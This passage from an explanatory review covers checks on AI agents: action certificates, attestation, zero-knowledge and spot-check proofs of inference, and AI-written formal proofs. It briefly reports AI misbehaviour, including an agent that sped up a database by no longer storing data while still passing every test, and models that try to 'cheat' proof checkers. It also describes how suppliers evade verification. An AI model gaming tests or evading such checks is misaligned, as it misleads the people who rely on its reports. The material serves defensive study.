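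That number is hard to reconcile with a 94 percent interception rate. At that rate, the verifier would block about 16 forbidden proposals for every one it missed. At least 625 of gpt-oss-20b's 690 retail conversations with a verifier contained a violation, which would imply about 10,000 rejections, but the verifiers issued only about 2,500 in all conversations with both models. Either the auditing program also counted proposals that the verifier had blocked, or the two figures refer to different sets of violations. The verifier probably caught missing identity checks but let most invented data through. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text has difficulty determining where an identifier came from.

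Both models are small, and each completed less than 30 percent of the tasks, even counting unsafe completions. The safe success rate can't exceed the overall success rate, so much of the shortfall comes from weak agents. Agent-C's results with GPT-5, also on airline and retail tasks, suggest that a stronger model with a monitor that steers it towards permitted actions can do much better.

### Koomullil's pilots

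Koomullil's certificates replace the language-model verifier with conditions that Lean can check. The model's output counts as untrusted until a program turns it into structured data, such as the name of an action and its arguments. A certificate then states a property of that data, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. An auditor can repeat the check without the model's weights or prompts.

For actions, each tool has a precondition and a postcondition. Before deleting a file, for example, the program might check that the file is inside the permitted folder, belongs to the user and is more than 30 days old. If so, it deletes the file, checks that the result is as expected and issues a certificate. The certificates for a whole task form a chain in which each step starts from the state the previous step left.

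Koomullil, who works for Ascendr, Inc., is the paper's only author, so the same person designed the certificates and the tests. In the paper's favour, Koomullil registered the targets in advance and reports the ones that the certificates missed.

The action test used a GPT-5 agent with nine file tools and five tasks. The original plan was to hide malicious instructions in what the agent read, but in a preliminary check GPT-5 refused to follow them more than 95 percent of the time. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe proposals as if the agent had made them. Some targeted files outside the permitted folder, others called for deleting recent files or files belonging to someone else, and one sequence contained six deletions when the limit was five.

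| Protection | Unsafe proposals blocked | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 | 0 percent |
| List of forbidden text patterns | 5 of 18 (28 percent) | 11 to 50 percent |
| Lean-checked conditions | 12 of 18 (67 percent) | 44 to 89 percent |

None of the three arrangements blocked any of six legitimate destructive actions. The Lean-checked conditions missed their 95 percent target by a wide margin. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because six of the 18 proposals belong to the same sequence of deletions.

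The written conditions allowed all six proposals that got through. One moved a recent file, and the rule for moving files had no condition about age. The other five were the first five deletions in the sequence of six, and the program blocked the sixth because the limit was five. Koomullil says both that the program correctly permitted these five and that the log shows the rule to be too narrow. If the five deletions were acceptable, the test mislabeled them as unsafe, and the program stopped 12 of 13 real violations. If they weren't, the limit did not capture what its author wanted. In either case, the proof that every executed action met its conditions holds.

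A second certificate concerns search. Many systems look up documents by turning each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and picking the documents whose numbers are closest. Ideally, rewording a question moves it only slightly, while changing its meaning moves it further. Koomullil measures the largest shift $R_{\text{same}}$ among a set of harmless rewordings and the smallest shift $R_{\text{changed}}$ among a set of edits that alter the meaning. One part of the certificate is a theorem: none of the listed rewordings can change a document's similarity score by more than $R_{\text{same}}$. The other part is a premise to check for each text:

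$$R_{\text{changed}} > R_{\text{same}}$$

On 209 short questions, the premise held for 30 percent with a commercial embedding model from OpenAI and for 20 percent with an open one. On 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens, it held for all 64 with the OpenAI model and for 63 with the open one. This is probably because embeddings of short texts depend heavily on wording. "Can I return a kettle that works?" and "Can I return a kettle that doesn't work?" have very similar wording, while a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original.

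Even on the long passages, the certificate was little help in predicting search results. A harmless rewording changed the ten best matches in 63 percent of cases with OpenAI's model and 73 percent with the open model, and the certificate didn't predict which rewordings would do so. The theorem is correct, but it allows a shift large enough to reorder the results.

The certificate that blocks answers contradicted by their sources did better. It caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted while wrongly blocking 6.4 percent of answers, whereas a simple similarity score had to block 26.6 percent to catch them all. But Koomullil had revised some of the hypotheses after earlier versions of this test, so the result needs independent replication.

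### Extending the rules

Koomullil responds to the missed target by arguing that someone can find the missing condition in the logs and add it. This is convincing for the recent file, since adding an age condition to the rule for moving files takes one line and would raise the score to 13 of 18, or 72 percent. But blocking the five deletions would require either forbidding all deletion, in a task that allows up to five, or finding a condition that separates good deletions from bad ones.

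The logs were also easier to read than they would be in practice. They recorded the failed condition and the value that caused it for every blocked action, but gaps in the checks show up in the unsafe actions that were allowed. Koomullil could identify those because they had been labelled unsafe before the experiment. In the shop's log, an improper refund that meets every condition looks the same as a proper one, and the shop may learn of it only when the accounts don't add up.

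Based on their own records, Sah and colleagues suggest extending the checks to reject any identifier that didn't appear in an earlier tool result. A conventional program could enforce this rule, which would stop an agent from inventing customer numbers, but the researchers haven't tested it. The rule would also have to accept details that the customer supplied, so that it didn't block legitimate requests. As in the example with 100 complaints, blocking invented numbers would raise safe success only if the agent then asked for the real ones.

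Developers can also look for gaps before anything goes wrong. *Veritas* (2026) does this for the programs that grade agents on τ²-bench, a related benchmark. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, a program altered the correct sequence of actions to generate new versions, including near-misses that the grader should reject. The grader judged every version correctly on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it accepted at least one near-miss, although it rejected an agent that did nothing.

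The shop could test its refund rule the same way, starting from a proper refund and changing one detail at a time, such as the order number, the amount or the number of payments. Paying the same refund twice would show that the rule has no limit per order. Someone still has to say which variations are wrong, and the test can only vary details that the harness records. The harness doesn't yet record whether the kettle was really broken.

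## Cryptographic and hardware evidence of what was computed

The harness enforces its 200-euro limit whichever model writes the proposals, but the shop's statistical certificate holds only for the tested model, and the supplier could switch to another without telling the shop. The shop therefore wants evidence that the stated model, with the stated weights and settings, produced each reply from the given input.

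Suppliers can run a model incorrectly without meaning to. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference version in how the model called tools. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from drawing the most probable tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

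A proof that a particular model produced an answer can be correct even if the answer is bad. If the named model reads an honest complaint about a kettle and offers 5,000 euros, perfect evidence will only confirm that it made the offer. The four main ways to get such evidence differ in what the shop has to trust, what it needs in order to check the evidence, and how much they cost.

### Hashes and signatures on weights

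A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, that is typically 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of a model's weights and sign it with a private key. Anyone with a copy of the file can then recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Changing a single bit in a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes, gives a completely different hash.

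The check is reliable only if the hash function is secure and the developer has kept the signing key secret. The checker needs the file, the published hash and the developer's public key, and only has to read the file once, which takes minutes.

However, only the supplier has the file. Even if it can produce a file with the right hash, it may have used another one to answer the customer. The hash is mainly useful as a reference point for the other methods, which link a reply to a particular set of weights.

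A hash of the weights also does not cover the settings and software that help determine a reply, so *Seal, Then Sample* calls such hashes "necessary and not sufficient". Someone also has to confirm that the hashed weights belong to the model the shop tested, because a supplier can attach any product name to any hash.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a version that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models. The evidence comes about as follows:

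1. When the sealed system starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The processor signs this hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and the GPU signs a report of its own.
3. The shop checks that both signatures lead back to the manufacturers and that the hash matches the software it expects.

The hash covers the software at launch. To extend the evidence to the weights, that software has to check the weights file while loading it, and someone has to inspect the software to confirm that it does. Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust, but Verify* that the right model may be running in the sealed area while a program outside it answers the customers. One remedy is for the sealed software to create its own signing key, include the public half in the attestation, and sign every reply.

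The shop needs no weights or GPU for this check, only the manufacturers' public keys and the expected hash. But it has to trust that the chip makers' designs have no exploitable flaws and that nobody has stolen their signing keys. Researchers have found weaknesses in trusted hardware before, so a checker should also reject machines that lack current security updates. Physical access to the machine is a particular concern because the supplier has it, and the supplier is the party the shop wants to check.

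Attestation is quick. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a complete check of the processor and GPU took about 1.2 seconds. Encrypting traffic between the chips causes a larger slowdown while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 percent on NVIDIA's B200 in well-configured systems and 30 to 40 percent in poorly configured ones.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger loss on an older GPU in a commercial cloud. Throughput fell 15 percent, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, for a model with 7 billion parameters, and 17 percent, from 994 to 820, for one with 30 billion. (The paper reports 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides the difference by the lower figure.) The first token also took 22 to 28 percent longer to arrive. The two studies used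 different chips, models and software, so their results don't contradict each other. A buyer should measure the loss on its own system.

Neither study tested whether the sealed area keeps attackers out. Asad and Grunseid explicitly assume it does, and Wang, Waqas and Smith had turned off Secure Boot, a safeguard for the software that starts the machine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and Freivalds published a shortcut for checking such products in 1977. Suppose the supplier claims that

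$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry should be 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies both sides by the column (2, 3) instead of redoing the matrix multiplication. On the left side, multiplying the second matrix by this column gives (28, 38), and multiplying the first matrix by that result gives (104, 236). The right side gives (104, 239), so the claim is false.

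For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, this check needs about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than the full product. A wrong product passes only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. Cryptographic systems draw these numbers from about $10^{76}$ possible values, so this practically never happens.

The shortcut requires seeing the matrices, but the supplier may want to keep its weights secret. The supplier therefore commits to the weights and all intermediate results by publishing short fingerprints that it can't later match to different values. The proof system runs similar random tests on the committed values. For steps that aren't matrix products, it checks that each input-output pair appears in a table of permitted pairs. The random numbers usually come from a hash of the commitments, so the supplier can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

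The checker needs the proof, the prompt, the reply and the commitment to the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of the network and links these proofs with hashes. Its checker also compares the commitment with the model's announced identity. Each layer adds about 6.9 kilobytes to the proof for models up to the width of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Different machines can prove different layers at the same time.

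The guarantee assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve in practice. Many systems also require a trustworthy setup to generate public parameters, because anyone who keeps the secret number used in the setup can forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* generated its parameters locally, which is fine for measuring speed but wouldn't be secure in a real service.

These proofs work with exact whole numbers, whereas models normally run on rounded decimals, so the supplier's proof covers a converted version of the model. *Seal, Then Sample* compared the original and converted versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on about 335,000 positions in ordinary text. The two versions agreed on the most probable next token about 85 percent of the time. An early conversion had produced nonsense, and a proof that the nonsense was computed correctly would still have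 been valid. The shop would therefore have to run its 3,000-email test on the converted model.

Proving takes far longer than running the model. Karvonen and colleagues report proving times of 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with zkLLM, a 2024 system, and 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model with a 2025 system. They also repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days for a 2,000-token reply, which is probably too high because it assumes a separate pass for each token. As they explain elsewhere, the network can process all the tokens in a single pass once the reply exists.

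Three papers from 2026 give newer figures. *zkLLMPoT* is about proving how a developer trained a model, but its method includes a proof of one pass through the network. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* measures proofs for several sizes of GPT-2. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a method that can prove all of a model or only a random part.

| System | Parameters | Maximum tokens | Part proved | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
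| *zkLLMPoT* | 0.125 billion | 512 | The operations its proof covers | 16 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 | The operations its proof covers | 131 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 | The model | 526 seconds |
| *Seal, Then Sample*, TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 8 | All 47 parts | 1,256 seconds |
| *Seal, Then Sample*, Llama 2 | 70 billion | 8 | 5 of 163 parts | 1,259 seconds |

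The times come from different machines and proofs of different scope, so they can't be used to rank the systems. At 13 billion parameters, the time has fallen from 803 to 131 seconds in two years. That is still too slow for an ordinary chat, but the shop could wait two minutes before a large payment.

Even a complete proof doesn't show that the supplier did as much work as it charged for. *Seal, Then Sample* cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a supplier with secret weights commits to a model that needs far less computation than the one advertised. The proof is still valid because the equations hold for those weights. Publishing the weights, or having a trusted party examine them, makes this attack much harder.

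### Commitments and spot checks

A cheaper approach is to check a random part of each computation:

1. The server runs the model and records the values that pass between its layers.
2. It hashes each record, hashes the results together in groups, and continues until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The server sends the root with the reply.
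3. The checker then picks some layers at random.
4. The server reveals the inputs and outputs of those layers, with the hashes that connect them to the root. The checker recomputes the layers, or the server proves them cryptographically.

If the server changed a record after sending the root, the hashes would no longer match. The method assumes that the hash function is secure, that the layers are chosen at random, and that the server does not learn the choice before it commits.

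Suppose a network has 80 layers, the server has altered one of them, and the checker opens 8 at random. The altered layer is equally likely to be any of the 80, so the chance that it is among the 8 is 8/80, or 10 percent. In general, if $b$ of $M$ layers are altered and the checker opens $s$, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - \binom{M-b}{s}\Big/\binom{M}{s}$$

If the server makes the same alteration on 50 requests and the checker draws new layers each time, the chance of catching it at least once is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5 percent.

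This suits a business that worries about a supplier cutting costs. A supplier that fakes half of the 80 layers to save computing time has a 99.7 percent chance of being caught on a single request. But someone who wants to change one valuable reply may need to falsify only one layer, once, and will escape detection 90 percent of the time. If the server falsifies one layer in only one request out of 100, the client has to check about 5,000 requests to have a 99.5 percent chance of catching it.

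*Seal, Then Sample* applied this approach to the 70-billion-parameter model in the table. Of the five parts proved, two are always the same because they tie the computation to the prompt and the reply. The other three are drawn at random from 161, so a check has a 1.9 percent chance of catching a single false part among those 161. Catching a repeated alteration with 50 percent probability would take 37 independent checks, and reaching 95 percent would take 160. To deter a supplier that cares only about money, a fine would therefore have to be at least 54 times the gain from cheating.

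Checking the 70-billion-parameter proof took 46 seconds and did not require the model's weights. The most demanding step was running the whole-number version of the model, which took 13.5 hours on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, for a context of at most eight tokens. The researchers did this once, and they work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol in a commercial network, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

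They also showed that the sampling can fail if the software derives the random choice from the server's own commitment, because the server can keep changing its commitment slightly until the choice misses the false part. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At the settings for the 70-billion-parameter model, the server would need 1.02 attempts on average. The checker or a public source should therefore supply the random choice after the server commits, and the server must be allowed only one commitment per request. The protocol can prove twelve TinyLlama requests together in 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately, but they then count as one check because they share a random choice.

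Recomputing a few values is much faster than proving them. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) adds 98.6 milliseconds of server work to a reply that takes 10.2 seconds to generate with a 13-billion-parameter model. The checker needs 12 milliseconds and no GPU, but it needs the weights of the layers it checks. On newer models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, the server's extra work also stayed below 1 percent.

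Baser and colleagues prefer to check the layers that affect the output most. But if the choice is predictable, a cheating server can alter the others, so they propose mixing in random choices. They report detecting 96 percent of attacks, which is a result for the attacks they tried. Against an attacker who adapts, the chance of detection depends on how likely the altered layer is to be checked and how many of its values are wrong. If the checker picks the layer with a probability of 10 percent, samples 100 of its values, and 1 percent of them are wrong, the chance is

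$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.99^{100}) \approx 6.3\%$$

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) check a path through the network instead of whole layers. The checker starts at a random output neuron, recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it, moves to one of those at random, and repeats until it reaches the input. Checking isolated neurons worked less well, because a false computation tended to differ from the true one only in the later layers. Anchuri and colleagues report that their method takes milliseconds to produce a proof, while full cryptographic proofs take minutes, although its proofs are somewhat larger.

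The checker needs only a commitment to the weights, but the server must reveal some of its weights and internal values. The security argument covers a server that uses a substantially different model. Anchuri and colleagues do not prove that the method is secure against a server that carefully forges its records, although every forgery they tried failed.

Another approach uses two servers, at least one of which has to be honest. If the servers give different answers, they compare their records at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where they first diverge, and so on. With a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first step where they disagree, and the checker recomputes only that step.

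### Replay and rounding

A checker that has the weights can also rerun the model on part of a reply and compare the text. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, generating 792 tokens took 32.1 seconds, while regenerating the last 50 from the text before them took 2.6 seconds. Several checkers can each take random segments, with the same arithmetic as for layers. But both sides must use identical hardware and software, or a correctly generated reply may not match.

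The mismatch comes from rounding. Computers store most decimals with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on its design, its software and how many other requests it is processing at the time.

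These differences are usually harmless. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which is ranked higher, and the rest of the text then differs. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different replies.

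One solution is to fix the order of the additions. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at full speed, rechecks them with a fixed order, and goes back if the results differ. This makes a service consistent with itself, but a checker with different equipment may still get a different result. *EigenAI* (2026) requires a single type of GPU because different generations round slightly differently. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can also produce different results, even if each gives the same result every time.

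Another solution is to tolerate small differences. Karvonen and colleagues use the way most software draws a token, which is to add a random number to each token's logit and choose the token with the highest total. If the supplier and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers, so the checker can work out which token should have been chosen. If the supplier's token has a total of 7.30 and the checker's has 7.31, rounding may explain the difference. A gap of 3 almost certainly has another cause. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

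More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a supplier that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits from an honest one. The checker has to run the model, but it can process a finished reply several times faster than the supplier generated it.

Any tolerance also gives a dishonest supplier some room to cheat. The more types of hardware the checker accepts, the more variation it has to allow. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU for a 30-billion-parameter model, a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect. Whenever the refund model is almost undecided between paying and refusing, a supplier could choose "refuse" and blame rounding, and the customer would have no way to prove otherwise.

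Small deviations can also add up across the network's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a construction by Zamir in which deviations small enough to pass the check at every layer together determine the final output. A system that checks each layer to within a tolerance therefore needs a separate argument that the final output is correct, and no general argument of this kind exists yet.

Some methods compare the model's internal values instead of tokens. The supplier sends a compressed record of those values, and the checker reruns the model on the reply to see if the record fits. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how the reply was produced. A supplier could write its own reply, run the correct model over it and send a matching record.

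Yuan and colleagues ask many suppliers the same questions and flag those whose answers differ from the rest, without using replay or proofs. The method doesn't require access to model weights, but it works only if most suppliers are honest. Their test compared three clearly different models. Several of the researchers work for organisations that are building such a supplier network.

### Proving a computation and proving a claim

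For some tasks, it is enough to show that an answer is correct, whichever model produced it. In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a checker that a claim is true by answering the checker's random questions, and the checker then accepts or rejects the claim. A good protocol is sound in the cryptographic sense, meaning there is a stated limit on the chance that the checker accepts a false claim. It is also complete, meaning a capable prover can convince the checker of a true claim with high probability.

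The standard example uses two graphs, which are diagrams of dots joined by lines. The prover claims they are different, meaning no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one graph, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A capable prover can always tell if the graphs are different, but if they are the same, it can only guess and is right half the time. The probability that a false claim passes 23 rounds is $2^{-23}$, or about one in 8.4 million.

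Most zero-knowledge proofs of inference build on the same mathematics, but they show only that a certain computation gives a certain output, which can be true even when the output is wrong. An accepted proof that two graphs differ is evidence for the answer itself, and the checker doesn't need to know anything about the prover's weights, hardware or honesty. However, an answer can be proved this way only if it is a mathematically precise claim.

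*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can act as the prover. Its benchmark has 100 cases, and each protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most $2^{-23}$. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 cases on average. It passed 21 of the 40 that require several rounds of messages, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra passed about 9.

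The selection of cases probably favours Sol, because Shu and colleagues kept only those that Sol could complete when given a reference solution and that at least one weaker model failed. In 8 of the 40 cases with several rounds, Sol found the right method but still failed to complete the proof. Such failures leave a true claim unproved, which is inconvenient for someone relying on the checker but safe, because no false claim is accepted.

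## Case reports on systems described as verified

Several groups have tested software that had formal proofs for remaining bugs. The bugs they found were in the specifications, the unproved code around the proved part, or the verification tools.

### Proofs written by people

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing C compilers with a tool that writes random programs. The researchers translated each program with several compilers and compared how the translated versions behaved, since a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs.

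CompCert's proof covers the stages that transform and optimise a program. Tests using about six years of processor time found no wrong translations in those stages, although every other compiler tested had bugs there. Earlier versions of CompCert did make mistakes in the front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor was also incomplete. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, but the description set no limit on the number's size, so the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist and still be correct according to the proof. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

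Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In systems of this kind, several servers hold copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent when messages get lost or a server fails. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code:

- Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and other programs.
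- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools, and one of these could make the verifier approve an incorrect program.

The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, but the bugs they found elsewhere could crash servers or send wrong results to clients. For the refund agent, this suggests testing the code that reads proposals and communicates with the payment service, because the proved comparison with 200 euros is the part least likely to fail.

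Sometimes part of the proof is missing. Symbolic Software (2026) reports such a case in Cryspen's library for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that is designed to withstand quantum computers. The formal specification had contained an error since its first version in August 2024. Trying to prove that the code matched the specification should have exposed the error, but the build file configured the prover to accept the relevant module's proofs without checking them. The project's status page still marked the module as verified. This is one side's account in a public dispute. Because the error is in the specification, the code that people run may well be correct.

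### Proofs written by AI

Proofs like these used to take experts years. In 2026, language models wrote many of them, and a conventional program checked each step. The theorems are about software and establish nothing about the models that wrote the proofs. A model could write a correct proof about a compression program and still propose a mistaken 5,000-euro refund. The model's unreliability doesn't weaken the proof, because the checker applies the same rules no matter who wrote it.

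Costs have fallen considerably. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line of code, with large differences between algorithms and models. It adds that Lean catches most errors, although models still try to "cheat". *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a program that wrote a new proof for a widely used library in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees. That price excludes the contracts, which state what the library's functions must do, and a set of trusted definitions. CryptoProver received both at the start.

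CryptoProver also verified the portable version of a ChaCha20 cipher implementation, but not the faster versions, which use special processor instructions to handle several numbers at once. An ordinary PC would normally run one of the faster versions, so a user who reads that the library is verified may be running code that the proof doesn't cover.

### lean-zip

lean-zip is a compression program written in Lean, which ten AI agents built and proved. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original:

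$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

for any data $d$ smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level $\ell$. This alone would also hold for a program that stored the data unchanged, so lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can send a file that no honest program would produce.

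*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes using Anthropic's Claude to attack the program, lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up when it learned that the code had a proof. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in many variations of an input and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they led to the discovery of two other bugs.

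The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A ZIP file records how much data it contains. If the recorded size in a 156-byte file is several billion gigabytes, lean-zip tries to reserve that much memory and crashes.

The second was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes. The computer holds this sum in 64 bits, so it starts again from zero at $2^{64}$. For the largest possible $n$, the calculation gives

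$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) - 2^{64} = 23$$

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, but the program runs as if it had far more space and can write past the end. Attackers often use errors of this kind to take over a machine. Every proof about a running Lean program had relied on the assumption that this code was correct.

These results favour formal verification, since a determined search found no errors in the proved code. The blog post's title is somewhat unfair, because nobody had proved the whole program correct. A user who extracts archives from strangers still needs to know that the proof does not cover the archive reader.

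The proof also helped make lean-zip faster. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes how AI agents kept rewriting the program for speed, while Lean rechecked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds and a Rust program took 5.77, although other programs were faster still and lean-zip used more memory. Lorica contrasts this with a case in which an agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test.

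### The Signal protocol

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had verified security properties of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, in four weeks. AI agents based on Google's Gemini models wrote the proofs. The proofs are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect that reasoning to individual processor instructions.

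Libnanews' *Signal* describes the scope of the proofs more precisely than most reports. They cover the methods for starting a conversation and for changing keys as it continues. They establish confidentiality, authentication, and certain protections after an attacker has compromised a device. The proofs rely on unproved assumptions about the low-level cryptographic operations. The proved program is a build for 64-bit Arm processors running Linux, so an iPhone runs a different one.

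Some coverage claimed much more. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) extends the result to WhatsApp in its headline, but WhatsApp distributes its own software. Tom's Hardware concludes that "Signal is safe", but also notes that the proof probably wouldn't catch extra code in the app that copied messages. Such code could read a message before libsignal encrypts it without making any theorem about libsignal false.

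The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine being correct. That is 0.4 percent of the length of the proofs, but an outsider who checked 500 lines a day would still need 52 working days. Human experts at DeepMind wrote the specifications with AI models and reviewed every one, and agents flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for a person to check again. The researchers report that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". One of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, told *Wired* that he doesn't want AI to set both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be taking exams it had written itself, according to the Spanish site Xataka's article *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*.

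To test the specifications, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Each time, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This rules out specifications so weak that any program would meet them, but two bugs are little evidence of how many others the specifications would miss. Even if the two were a random sample of all possible bugs, specifications that catch only a quarter of such bugs would catch both about 6 percent of the time.

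The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost and that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the analysis. The four weeks are therefore a poor guide to how long a project without such earlier work would take.

DeepMind is publishing its specifications and proofs, which lets others look for mistakes. A second effort, the public project Signal Shot, could make mistakes easier to find. In it, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO (the organisation that develops Lean) aim to verify the protocol and its implementation in the programming language Rust (Lean FRO, 2026). If the two teams write their specifications independently, any disagreement between them will show where at least one is wrong.

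### Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem chose a simpler property and applied it to much more software. They used Rocq, a proof checker comparable to Lean. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude proved that 239 entry points (functions through which other programs use a library) in 123 open-source libraries don't crash under stated conditions.

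The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which call a function with many generated inputs. Claude turned each test into a statement about every input within certain limits. RBC-Ukraine's account mentions no human review of these statements. There is less to get wrong than in Signal's case, because specifying that a library doesn't crash requires no knowledge of what the library is for. The property is weak for the same reason, and even an image decoder that turned every picture black would satisfy it.

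The search for proofs found hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs.

These proofs are also about compiled programs, here for RISC-V processors and a simplified model of Linux. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time and contain all the code they need. Most PCs and phones use other processors, so they run different compiled files that the theorems don't cover. The bugs can affect those builds too, because a mistake in the source code usually ends up in every build.

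A separate Anthropic experiment suggests how much it helps to know which property to check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs in which a program breaks one of its own rules. The model had to work out the rule from the code in one setting, while the researchers supplied it in the other.

| Method | Bugs found, rule not given | Bugs found, rule given |
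|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (tracing a program with unknowns as inputs) | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

Newer models remembered many of the older bugs from their training data, but that can't explain the difference between the columns, since both cover the same bugs. The second column still overstates the value of a good specification, because the researchers gave the models a strong hint by supplying a rule they knew the program broke. Someone writing a real specification has to list the important rules without knowing which ones the program breaks.

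The experiment also led to the discovery of new bugs in the Rust compiler and in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the operating system's core runs them. People rely on both tools to catch mistakes in other software.

### Keles's objection

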